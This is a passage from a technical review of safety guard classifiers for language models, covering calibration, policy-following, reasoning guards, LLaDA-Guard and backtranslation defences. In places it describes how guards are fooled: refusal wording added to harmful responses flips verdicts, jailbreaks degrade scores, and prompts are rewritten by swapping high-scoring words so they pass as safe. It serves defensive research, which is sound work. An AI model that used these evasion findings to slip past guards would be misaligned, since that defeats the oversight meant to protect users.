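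The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) deals with disagreement by adding a third label, "controversial". Operators can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find such items among 1.19 million training examples, the team trained one set of models with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones. Each set labelled data it hadn't trained on, and the team marked an item "controversial" when the two sets gave conflicting verdicts. The report also describes a separate streaming version that scores responses as they are written.

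The method uses the prior that a guard with a one-token verdict learns from the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data. The Qwen Team found that doubling the safe examples changed some borderline verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe". Bayes' rule predicts this change because doubling the safe examples halves the odds of "unsafe", which lowers a score of 0.60 to 0.43.

No single mode suits every benchmark. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 82.8% in loose mode and 68.9% in strict mode. On NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, strict mode is better, with an F1 of 91.4% compared with 76.0% for loose mode. The Qwen3Guard report's average of 90.0% over seven sets of English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each set. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2% for strict and 86.3% for loose, both slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an older guard in the same comparison.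 An operator can expect some of the benefit of switching only if they know which mode matches their policy.

### Supplying the policy at run time

If a guard learns its policy entirely in training, changing a rule means collecting new labels and training again. Llama Guard avoids part of this work because the policy is in its input. Inan and colleagues tested how well it adapts, using OpenAI's moderation set:

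| Input to Llama Guard | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Its own policy | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories with short descriptions | 0.847 |
| The same, with two to four examples per category | 0.872 |

The new policy text made little difference by itself. This may be because the two policies overlap, which left little to adapt to, or because the guard relies mostly on its training. Further fine-tuning is another option, and a guard's earlier training helps with it. Llama Guard needed only 20% of ToxicChat's training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

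In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI announced two open-weight models designed mainly to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. A team can update the policy quickly because it isn't part of the training (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*).

Following an unfamiliar policy is still hard. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 with reasoning. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 47%. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a model that works directly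 from the policy.

When a policy $\pi$ is supplied at run time, the score becomes $p(v \mid x, y, \pi)$, so any edit to the policy can change the scores of exchanges unrelated to the edit. A threshold chosen under the old wording may then give a different false-positive rate. An operator can rewrite a rule in minutes, but certifying a low false-positive rate again takes thousands of examples that are harmless under the new policy.

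### Guards that reason before the verdict

In the designs described so far, the model gives its verdict first. ShieldGemma's prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, but only after answering "Yes" or "No", when the reasoning can no longer affect the score. Reasoning guards instead write an analysis of the exchange first, then a verdict that depends on it.

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained such a guard in two stages. First, GPT-4o received about 127,000 exchanges with their correct labels and wrote reasoning leading to each label, and a smaller model learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the verdict. In the second stage, the smaller model classified each exchange several times. If some runs were right and others wrong, it was then trained to prefer the right ones, with more weight on exchanges it usually got wrong.

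The largest GuardReasoner model, with eight billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 81.1% on six sets of prompts, compared with 78.0% for WildGuard. Reasoning may not be the main cause of this difference. GuardReasoner beat WildGuard by eight points on ToxicChat, whose training data it had used, but by only 0.3 on WildGuard's own test set, and it scored seven points lower on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling general-purpose models to reason first also had mixed results on the same tests. GPT-4o's average rose from 70.0% to 78.0%, but GPT-4's rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

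Reasoning also changes what the probability of the verdict token means. Let $r$ be the reasoning text. The guard's overall probability is an average over everything it could have written:

$$p(v \mid x, y) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x, y)\; p(v \mid x, y, r)$$

A single run gives only the last factor for one $r$. If the reasoning concludes that the request is dangerous, "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, even if the case was doubtful at the start. The uncertainty is then in which argument the model writes. Suppose the reasoning concludes "unsafe" in seven of ten runs, with a score of 0.99 each time, and "safe" in the other three, with a score of 0.01. The average is 0.70, but the score from any one run suggests near certainty.

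Repeated runs can recover a usable score, but ten runs take ten times as much compute, and their average has a standard error of about 0.14 in this example. If each run ends in a plain verdict, the share of "unsafe" verdicts can take only eleven values. This is too coarse for setting a false-positive rate of 0.05%, because many more than one in 2,000 harmless exchanges may get the highest value.

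An operator may not see a probability. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a version configured to end each reply with a word that means either "violation" or "safe". A reviewer can check the reasoning before that word, but OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy.

Reasoning is also slow, so for its own products OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning guard checks. It sometimes runs the check in the background while the user sees the response, and intervenes if the guard finds a violation.

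### PL-Guard: separate statements joined by rules

A single verdict combines two tasks, establishing what is in the exchange and deciding whether the policy allows it. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, give only the first to a language model. Their system works in five steps:

1. Before deployment, the developers turn the policy into true-or-false statements and rules. One statement is that the prompt seeks help with wrongdoing and another is that the response gives steps. A rule defines unsafe compliance as the combination of the two.
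2. The guarded model drafts a response.
3. For each statement, a language model processes the prompt, the draft and the statement. PL-Guard divides the probability of "True" by the sum for "True" and "False".
4. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, computes the probability that each rule applies.
5. If any rule for unsafe compliance exceeds 0.5, the guarded model has to refuse or rewrite. If only a rule for over-refusal does, the model has to answer helpfully. Otherwise the recommendation is to keep the draft.

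One test prompt asked how to blow up a balloon. PL-Guard gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was benign. The product, 0.54, was high enough to trigger the over-refusal rule, and the final response answered the question.

Multiplying is correct only if the statements are independent, and statements about the same exchange rarely are. If a harmful request and a harmful response each have a probability of 0.7, their product is 0.49, just below the threshold. But if the two always occur together, the probability of both is 0.7. Combining alternative rules causes the opposite error. With eight independent rules that each have a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one applies is 57%, even though no single rule is likely to apply. PL-Guard avoids the second error by acting only on the strongest rule.

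Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that can sound alarming. Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, wrote the responses, and a separate Qwen model graded them. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Method | Unsafe answers to 200 harmful prompts | Refusals of 250 harmless prompts | Seconds per prompt |
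|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 | 5 | 12.3 |
| Policy added to the model's own prompt | 0 | 83 | 14.8 |
| Language model as judge, one written verdict | 12 | 13 | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 | 30.4 |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe answers and caused 23 more needless refusals. The judge gave a written verdict without a score, so it had no threshold to adjust. The test therefore can't show whether the rules improved accuracy or just made the system stricter. The policy also fits the benchmark closely. It has separate rules for figurative language and for fiction and history, which are among XSTest's categories of harmless prompts.

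The clearer benefit is that a developer can trace an error to its source. PL-Guard's one unsafe answer was to a request for another person's official record. The system estimated a 0.060 probability that the request was harmful and a 0.107 probability that the response was, so the rule's probability was 0.006. The arithmetic was correct, but both inputs were too low. Chatterji and colleagues propose adding statements about whether the user is authorised to see such records. They also doubt that the answer was unsafe, since it directed the user to the proper government office.

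More detailed policies helped up to a point. Increasing the number of statements from four to 16 reduced unsafe answers from four to one and needless refusals from 41 to 36, but increasing it to 24 changed neither. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the statements' probabilities are uncalibrated. The lack of calibration matters more in PL-Guard than in a guard with a single score, because PL-Guard's rules multiply these probabilities and compare the result with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

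### How well calibrated the scores are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine open-weight guards on 12 datasets. Liu and colleagues computed each score from the probabilities of the two label words and grouped the verdicts into 15 confidence ranges. For prompts, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. For responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Liu and colleagues regard any error above 10% as poor.

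Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned 90% to 100% confidence to most of their verdicts, and too many of those verdicts were wrong. Most errors by the three Llama Guard versions were failures to flag harmful text. On WildGuard's test prompts, the first version missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones.

Some of the error, however, comes from correct verdicts with too little confidence. Overconfidence can never add more to the error than the share of wrong verdicts. For example, a guard that is always 100% confident and right 87% of the time is overconfident by 13 points. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, Llama Guard missed 13 but had a calibration error of 32.6%, so the other 20 points or so must come from underconfidence. An operator therefore can't fix the scores just by assuming that they are all too extreme.

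Two experiments help explain the errors. Liu and colleagues first gave the guards a prompt of a single space. WildGuard called it safe with a probability of 99.5%, but one NVIDIA guard gave only 29.4%, so the guards start from very different biases. They then paired real prompts with a blank response, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average probability of being safe of 62.9% after safe prompts, but 16.4% after unsafe ones. Its instructions were to classify the response, but it was still largely classifying the prompt.

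Calibration was much worse on prompts that contained jailbreaks. For all six guards that classify prompts, the table gives the calibration error in per cent, before and after two repairs:

| Guard | Ordinary prompts | With temperature scaling | With contextual calibration | Jailbreak prompts | With temperature scaling | With contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
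| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 46.2 | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 26.2 |

Scores for responses were more reliable than scores for prompts on the same jailbreaks, with errors between 12.1% and 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses.

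Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number $T$, which the operator fits on labelled examples. With $T = 2$, the difference of 2.2 in the earlier example becomes 1.1, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on XSTest and applied it everywhere else. This reduced the average error on responses for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 points, but had little effect on the error for prompts. Fitting $T$ on examples from the same source as the test data helped more. On WildGuard's test prompts, the XSTest temperature reduced Llama Guard's error from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training set reduced it to 19.9%.

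Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It measures the guard's bias on an empty input, such as a single space, and divides each verdict's probability by its probability on that input. Llama Guard assigns "safe" a probability of 75.5% on the space, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 75.5/24.5, or about 3.1, and a score of 0.40 rises to 0.67. This reduced the average error on ordinary prompts for five of the six guards, by at most three points, but it made seven of the nine guards worse on responses.

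WildGuard is the exception on prompts, probably because it gives the empty input a 99.5% probability of being safe. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. The calibration error fell almost to zero on two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but a guard that confidently flagged everything would also have almost no error there. On OpenAI's moderation set, which is mostly harmless, the error rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

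Temperature scaling rescales the difference between the two logits, and contextual calibration adds a constant to it, so neither changes the order in which a guard ranks exchanges. These repairs matter only when someone uses the probability itself, for instance to apply a standard threshold of 0.5 or to combine several scores as PL-Guard does.

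## Asking whether "safe" or "unsafe" better explains the text

A guard that predicts a single verdict word can label its training examples correctly without modelling most of the text. If one surface feature nearly always appears with one label, the guard can learn that feature and ignore the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. It works on the training data but fails on text where the feature no longer predicts the label.

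*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut of this kind in WildGuard's training data. The data contain 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. Most real refusals are harmless, but refusal wording can appear in harmful responses too. Feng and colleagues added such wording to 282 harmful responses without changing the harmful content. For 38% of the responses, at least one of three phrasings changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, compared with 0.7% for three control sentences. WildGuard caught 67% of the original responses but only 30% under all three phrasings. The eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which reasons before giving a verdict, changed its verdict on 16%.

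Class-conditional scoring estimates how probable the text is given each label, rather than how probable each label is given the text, and chooses the label that makes the text more probable. To estimate this well, a model has to predict every word in the text, including those that a classifier relying on a shortcut would ignore.

### Where the idea comes from

The approach is older than language-model guards. Researchers in machine translation call it a noisy-channel model, and *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) applied it to classification with GPT-2. One of the paper's examples is the film review "A three-hour cinema master class". A direct classifier compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" given the review. A noisy-channel classifier instead compares how probable the review is after each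 verdict.

With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the best noisy-channel method averaged 58.9% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 55.8% for the best direct method. But when Min and colleagues tuned both kinds of classifier on full training sets, the direct ones did better. Guards usually have tens of thousands of labelled examples, so this work gives little reason to expect a reversed guard to be more accurate overall.

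The stronger argument is about shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained classifiers of both kinds to recognise toxic online comments, using the same architecture and number of parameters. They measured accuracy on ordinary test comments and on the group of comments where each classifier did worst:

| What the classifier learns to predict | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
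|---|---|---|
| The label, given the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The label, and also the comment without a label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the classifiers learn during training. Once a shortcut gives the right label for most comments, a direct classifier has little error left to learn from. A class-conditional classifier still has to predict the words, so it continues to learn about the rest of the text. The middle row rules out the simpler explanation that any practice at predicting text would help.

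The improvement on the worst group came with an 11.6-point drop in ordinary accuracy. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the class-conditional method did worse on both measures when the genuine feature was an unreliable sign of the label. This could matter for guards, because the same words can be harmful in one context and harmless in another.

*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta et al., 2025) also found that, with full training data, class-conditional models that predict text from left to right were less accurate than standard direct classifiers across nine text-classification datasets. They tolerated less noise too. In the largest configuration, deleting 38% of the tokens reduced their F1 by a tenth, while the direct classifiers lost that much only when 51% were deleted. The direct classifiers were also well calibrated on the dataset the paper examined most closely. Reversing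 the question therefore doesn't guarantee robustness or calibration.

### How LLaDA-Guard computes its score

Lek and colleagues built their guard, LLaDA-Guard, on LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Most language models predict each token from the ones before it. LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, meaning that it was trained on texts with a random share of their tokens masked and learned to predict those tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

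LLaDA-Guard scores one region of the exchange at a time. To check an input, it scores the prompt. To check an output, it scores the response and leaves the whole prompt visible. The calculation has five steps:

1. The guard adds the label "unsafe" to the context.
2. It masks 15% of the region's tokens, chosen at random.
3. The model gives a probability for each token behind a mask. The guard adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and scales the sum to the length of the whole region.
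4. The guard repeats this with two more random masks and averages the three results.
5. It does the same with the label "safe" and subtracts the second average from the first.

Let $M$ be the region, $x_M$ its tokens and $x_{\bar M}$ the visible text outside it. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$s(M) = \log p(x_M \mid x_{\bar M}, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x_M \mid x_{\bar M}, \text{safe})$$

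For the $k$-th random mask, let $S_k$ be the set of hidden tokens and $V_k$ everything that remains visible. If the region has $n$ tokens and the mask hides $m$ of them, the estimate from that mask is

$$\hat\ell_k(y) = \frac{n}{m} \sum_{i \in S_k} \log p(x_i \mid V_k, y)$$

where $y$ is the label. The fraction $n/m$ does the scaling. The guard averages the three estimates to get $\hat\ell(y)$, its estimate of one of the two terms in the score.

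Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, so that each mask covers six of them and the scaling factor is 40/6. With invented probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

| | Under "unsafe" | Under "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of six log-probabilities, mask 1 | −6.00 | −6.30 |
| Mask 2 | −6.90 | −7.25 |
| Mask 3 | −6.00 | −6.34 |
| Average | −6.30 | −6.63 |
| Average × 40/6 | −42.0 | −44.2 |

The score is −42.0 − (−44.2) = 2.2. The exponential of 2.2 is about 9, so the prompt is nine times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe". With equal priors, the probability of "unsafe" is

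$$\sigma(2.2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.2}} \approx 0.90$$

A verdict-token guard uses the same formula on the difference between two logits. Here the difference is between two estimates for the text itself.

For an output check, the score includes the likelihood ratio of the response but not of the prompt. An alarming prompt therefore doesn't count directly against the response, though it can still influence the response's token probabilities.

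These estimates are rough. Three masks of 15% cover only about 39% of the tokens on average, so a decisive word has a 61% chance of never being masked. It can then affect the score only by changing the predictions for the masked words. Nie and colleagues instead draw the number of masked tokens at random, from one to the full length, which makes the average a bound on the true log-likelihood. A fixed rate of 15% doesn't generally give such a bound. Even with varied rates, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate takes at least 256 samples.

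The figure of −42.0 is therefore not an accurate log-likelihood, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma's guarantee doesn't apply. The guard can still work well if the difference between its two estimates separates safe from unsafe text. On validation data, the AUPRC stayed near 0.93 for masking rates up to 40%. Using more than one mask helped calibration most.

### The two training losses

Lek and colleagues trained the guard to reduce the sum of two losses. The moderation loss depends on the estimated score $\hat s$:

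$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mod}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\hat s) & \text{if the text is unsafe} \\ -\log\,(1 - \sigma(\hat s)) & \text{if it is safe} \end{cases}$$

The reconstruction loss is the negative log-likelihood estimate under the correct label $y^*$, and a constant $\lambda$ sets its weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mod}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\hat\ell(y^*)$$

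In the example, the moderation loss is 0.11 if the prompt is unsafe and 2.30 if it is safe. Both values would be the same if the estimates were −142.0 and −144.2, because the moderation loss depends only on the difference between the estimates. The reconstruction loss for an unsafe prompt would rise from 42.0 to 142.0, so including this loss keeps the model good at predicting the text.

The moderation loss, however, is the same cross-entropy loss that trains ordinary classifiers. The model can reduce it by making a few telltale tokens much more probable under one label, which would again be a shortcut. Li and colleagues trained their class-conditional classifiers without such a loss, so their results may not fully apply to LLaDA-Guard.

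The training set had 40,000 examples, with 10,000 each of safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe prompt-response pairs, and unsafe prompt-response pairs. Lek and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took under seven hours on one GPU.

### Detection and calibration

The comparison covers 12 other guards and six datasets that mix harmful and harmless items, three of prompts and three of responses. The table shows LLaDA-Guard and four of the others. The calibration error also includes PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, and the last column gives the share of those prompts that each guard correctly passed:

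| Guard | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | Expected calibration error | PHTest prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.91 | 92.66 | 0.0875 | 87.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.83 | 92.73 | 0.1091 | 77.0% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.23 | 90.58 | 0.1263 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 94.06 | 0.1384 | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.05 | 87.34 | 0.0951 | 94.8% |

LLaDA-Guard has the highest average F1, but it leads WildGuard by only 0.08 points, and each of the two scores higher on three of the six datasets. LLaDA-Guard's largest advantage is on ToxicChat (77.6 to 70.6), and WildGuard's is on the XSTest prompts (94.6 to 88.8). Qwen3Guard has a higher AUPRC than either, so it ranks harmful items above harmless ones more reliably.

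Qwen3Guard's lower F1 depends partly on its settings. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which does much worse than loose mode on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. On the OpenAI set, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Using the loose-mode scores for these two sets would raise Qwen3Guard's average to about 87, ahead of LLaDA-Guard. That average is too generous, because an operator has to choose one mode for all traffic. But on responses, changing the mode moved the smallest Qwen3Guard model's F1 by less than three points on every dataset, so Qwen3Guard might still beat LLaDA-Guard if it used loose mode throughout.

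The calibration result is more convincing. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest Brier score and the lowest average calibration error of all 13 guards, though Llama Guard 3, a verdict-token guard, comes close with an error of 0.0951. LLaDA-Guard's error ranges from 0.019 on one set of responses to 0.160 on OpenAI's moderation set. It exceeds 0.10 on three of the seven datasets, and Liu and colleagues, who studied guard calibration, call error above that level poor. Strict mode may also have hurt Qwen3Guard's calibration, since two of its largest errors are on PHTest and OpenAI's moderation set, where most or all items are harmless.

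To test whether the reconstruction score itself helps, Lek and colleagues also used LLaDA-Guard's weights to predict the verdict word directly. Across five datasets, reconstruction had a higher average F1 than direct prediction (83.3 vs. 79.2) and a higher average AUPRC (91.6 vs. 88.9). It improved F1 by 8.8 and 7.7 points on the two sets of responses, but by no more than 1.9 on any set of prompts.

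This test favours reconstruction because the model was trained to reconstruct text, not to give a verdict. A fairer comparison would train LLaDA a second time on the same 40,000 examples, as a verdict-token guard.

### Alarming words and their position

On PHTest, LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless prompts, about half of WildGuard's 23%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but it missed more harmful text on several other datasets.

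NotInject is a similar test with harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. It has 339 prompts, 113 each with one, two and three such words. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them. Among the prompts with three trigger words, Granite Guardian flagged 12, Qwen3Guard four, WildGuard three and ShieldGemma none. Apart from Granite Guardian, the models differ by only a few prompts.

A guard's score can depend on where a phrase appears as well as on its wording. Lek and colleagues revealed XSTest prompts to the guards 10% at a time and recomputed the score after each addition. The scores of verdict-token guards often jumped from low to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even when the full prompt was harmless. LLaDA-Guard's scores usually changed more gradually.

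Another experiment placed the decisive words at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added harmless filler. Several verdict-token guards became much less accurate when the decisive words came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1. Class-conditional scoring may not be the cause of this difference, because LLaDA also processes text in both directions, whereas the other guards process it from left to right. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of scoring and reading direction.

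Training data can also teach a model to judge text by its position. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave pairs of harmless questions to models that had been fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. One version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Before the fine-tuning, it had refused 4% of the second questions. Attacks often came late in the prompts used for fine-tuning, so the model could learn to treat any late text as suspicious. These defences are trained into the guarded model, but separate guards also learn from labelled examples and can pick up the same kind of pattern.

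### Does an unsafe prompt affect the verdict on a safe response?

An output guard should judge what the response contains. To test this, Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each one with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe prompt. The response stayed the same, so a guard that judged only the response would give the same verdict both times. The table shows how much the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose when the prompt was unsafe:

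| Guard | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |

The large increases matter because a guard with this bias can flag a model for correctly refusing an unsafe prompt, which makes the guard's warnings about outputs less informative.

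LLaDA-Guard does better than most, as expected from a score that leaves out the prompt's likelihood ratio. But ShieldGemma and NemoGuard do better still with an ordinary verdict token, which Lek and colleagues attribute to the two models' separate templates for classifying prompts and responses. ShieldGemma's result could also come from flagging few responses of any kind, but NemoGuard detects harm well, with an average F1 of 83.23, and is still barely affected by the prompt. Separate templates appear to solve this particular problem with less computation than class-conditional scoring.

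### How much is due to the training data?

LLaDA-Guard's resistance to shortcuts may come partly from its training data. About 71% of the examples are from Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset, and the rest are from WildGuard's training set. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that handle harmful requests in varied ways, such as explaining the danger or offering other help. Training on these responses may make a guard less likely to treat refusal wording as the sign of a safe response.

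Feng and colleagues tested two verdict-token guards trained on data from Aegis 2.0. Refusal wording changed the guards' verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9% of harmful responses, close to the 5.3% and 3.6% that control sentences changed. Better data nearly removed the shortcut without any change to the score. Feng and colleagues didn't test LLaDA-Guard, so its sensitivity to refusal wording is unknown.

NemoGuard's training method also comes from the Aegis 2.0 project, so comparing it with LLaDA-Guard partly tests whether the data explain LLaDA-Guard's advantage. LLaDA-Guard has a lower calibration error and passes more of the harmless PHTest prompts, so the data probably don't explain all of its advantage, although the two guards also have different base models.

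Other developers keep the verdict token and counter shortcuts in other ways. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a training set with 155,769 harmless "twins" of harmful prompts. Each twin has the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a different intent, so vocabulary alone can't predict the label. Feng and colleagues instead modified guards that were already trained, identifying and suppressing a small set of internal components associated with the refusal shortcut. Across seven guards, this reduced the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on normal detection.

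*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces Arbiter, a guard that writes the best case for a harmless reading of the prompt and the best case for a harmful one, then weighs them and gives a verdict. Arbiter outperformed the guards it was compared with on three benchmarks. Like LLaDA-Guard, it considers both labels before deciding, but it doesn't calculate how probable the prompt is under either. It also has to write three passages of reasoning before each verdict, so it is slower than a guard that answers with one token.

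### Costs and untested conditions

A verdict-token guard needs one pass through its model. LLaDA-Guard needs six because it uses three masks for each of two labels. The passes can run in parallel, which limits the delay but not the amount of computation. A service that checks every prompt and every response would need 12 passes per exchange instead of two.

Checking a response while the guarded model writes it would require even more computation. Left-to-right models can store their calculations for earlier tokens and reuse them as the text grows. Nie and colleagues note that LLaDA can't use this technique, so LLaDA-Guard would have to process the whole exchange again at every check.

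A left-to-right model could also do class-conditional scoring, and it would need only two passes to compute both log-likelihoods exactly. But it would have to predict the early tokens without the later ones, and might lose LLaDA-Guard's resistance to position effects. Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard only with verdict-token guards, so their results don't show whether masked diffusion is worth the extra passes.

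LLaDA-Guard can explain a verdict by masking one token at a time and recomputing the score to identify the words that contributed most to "unsafe". This could help an operator review a disputed refusal, but it takes 240 more passes for a 40-token prompt.

Lek and colleagues also used the method to rewrite unsafe prompts by replacing the highest-scoring words. Qwen3Guard classified 99% of the rewritten XSTest prompts as safe, but only 55% of those from ToxicChat and 17% of those from OpenAI's moderation set. A prompt classified as safe isn't necessarily useful. In one example, a request for ways to end the world became a request for ways to understand the concept of the universe.

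Lek and colleagues tested only English text with a fixed division into safe and unsafe, not policies supplied at run time. They warn against treating the results as evidence of robustness to adaptive jailbreaks. The average F1 and AUPRC also don't measure how many harmful exchanges LLaDA-Guard would catch at a false-positive rate as low as 0.05%, a rate closer to what a service with mostly harmless traffic needs.

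## Checking a response against its prompt and against a permitted domain

Verdict-token guards and LLaDA-Guard learn from thousands of examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Backtranslation and VALID need no such labels. Backtranslation infers from a response what the user probably wanted, then tests whether the guarded model refuses a plain version of that request. It uses likelihood only to catch bad guesses about the request. VALID is meant for chatbots with one narrow job. It decides every case by likelihood, rejecting responses that are too improbable as text about the permitted topic, and this supports a mathematical guarantee that holds for every prompt.

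### Recovering the request from the response

Safety training works best on plainly worded requests. A jailbreak disguises the request, but a harmful response usually gives it away, and an attacker has less control over the response than over the prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, turned this into a guard with four steps:

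1. The guarded model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a stock refusal and the process ends.
2. A second language model receives only the response and guesses the request behind it. Its instructions are to give the most harmful request if several are possible.
3. The guard computes how probable the start of the response is, given the inferred request. If it is too improbable, the guard assumes the guess was wrong and releases the response.
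4. Otherwise, the guarded model answers the inferred request. If it refuses, the user gets the stock refusal. If it complies, the user gets the original response.

In one of the paper's examples, a jailbreak led GPT-3.5 to write a plan for a theft. The second model inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target". GPT-3.5 refused that request, so the guard withheld the plan.

The guard needs no training, but it depends on the guarded model's own refusals. In Karne's experiment, Gemma refused some requests only when they were worded bluntly, and the guard could catch requests like these. If the guarded model would also answer the blunt version, backtranslation can't help.

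### The likelihood check

Let $x'$ be the inferred request and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the first $N$ tokens of the response. The check in step 3 uses their average log-probability under the guarded model:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at −2.0. With natural logarithms, the guard therefore discards the guess if the opening of the response has a perplexity above 7.4 given the inferred request.

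Suppose a user asks for a mushroom recipe and the second model, looking for the most harmful reading, infers a request for a poison. The guarded model would refuse that request, and the user would lose a harmless recipe. But a recipe is an unlikely response to a request for a poison. If the recipe's opening tokens have an average log-probability of −3.1 given the inferred request, the guard discards the inference and releases the recipe.

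Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold on Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model from 2023. They counted how many jailbreaks the guard stopped and had GPT-4 rate the answers to 80 harmless prompts from 1 to 10:

| Setting | Jailbreaks stopped | Average rating of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 8% | 6.80 |
| Guard without the likelihood check | 94% | 6.11 |
| Threshold of −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
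| Threshold of −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

The ratings allow a rough estimate of over-refusal. If every needless refusal scored 1 and all other answers kept their ratings, the guard refused about 12% of the harmless prompts without the check and about 8% with it, at a threshold of −2.0. So the check removed perhaps a third of the needless refusals.

It can also let harmful responses through. A poor fit means the guess was probably wrong, which is no evidence that the response is safe, yet the guard releases the response without further testing. With the stricter threshold of −1.0, the guard discarded more guesses, and two more of the 50 jailbreaks succeeded. An operator could instead send responses whose guesses are discarded to a different kind of guard.

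The check also doesn't compare the response's likelihood with and without the inferred request, so a response with an unusual opening can fail even if the second model inferred the request correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second model may not recover the request from a response written in cipher.

### Attackers who can query the guarded system

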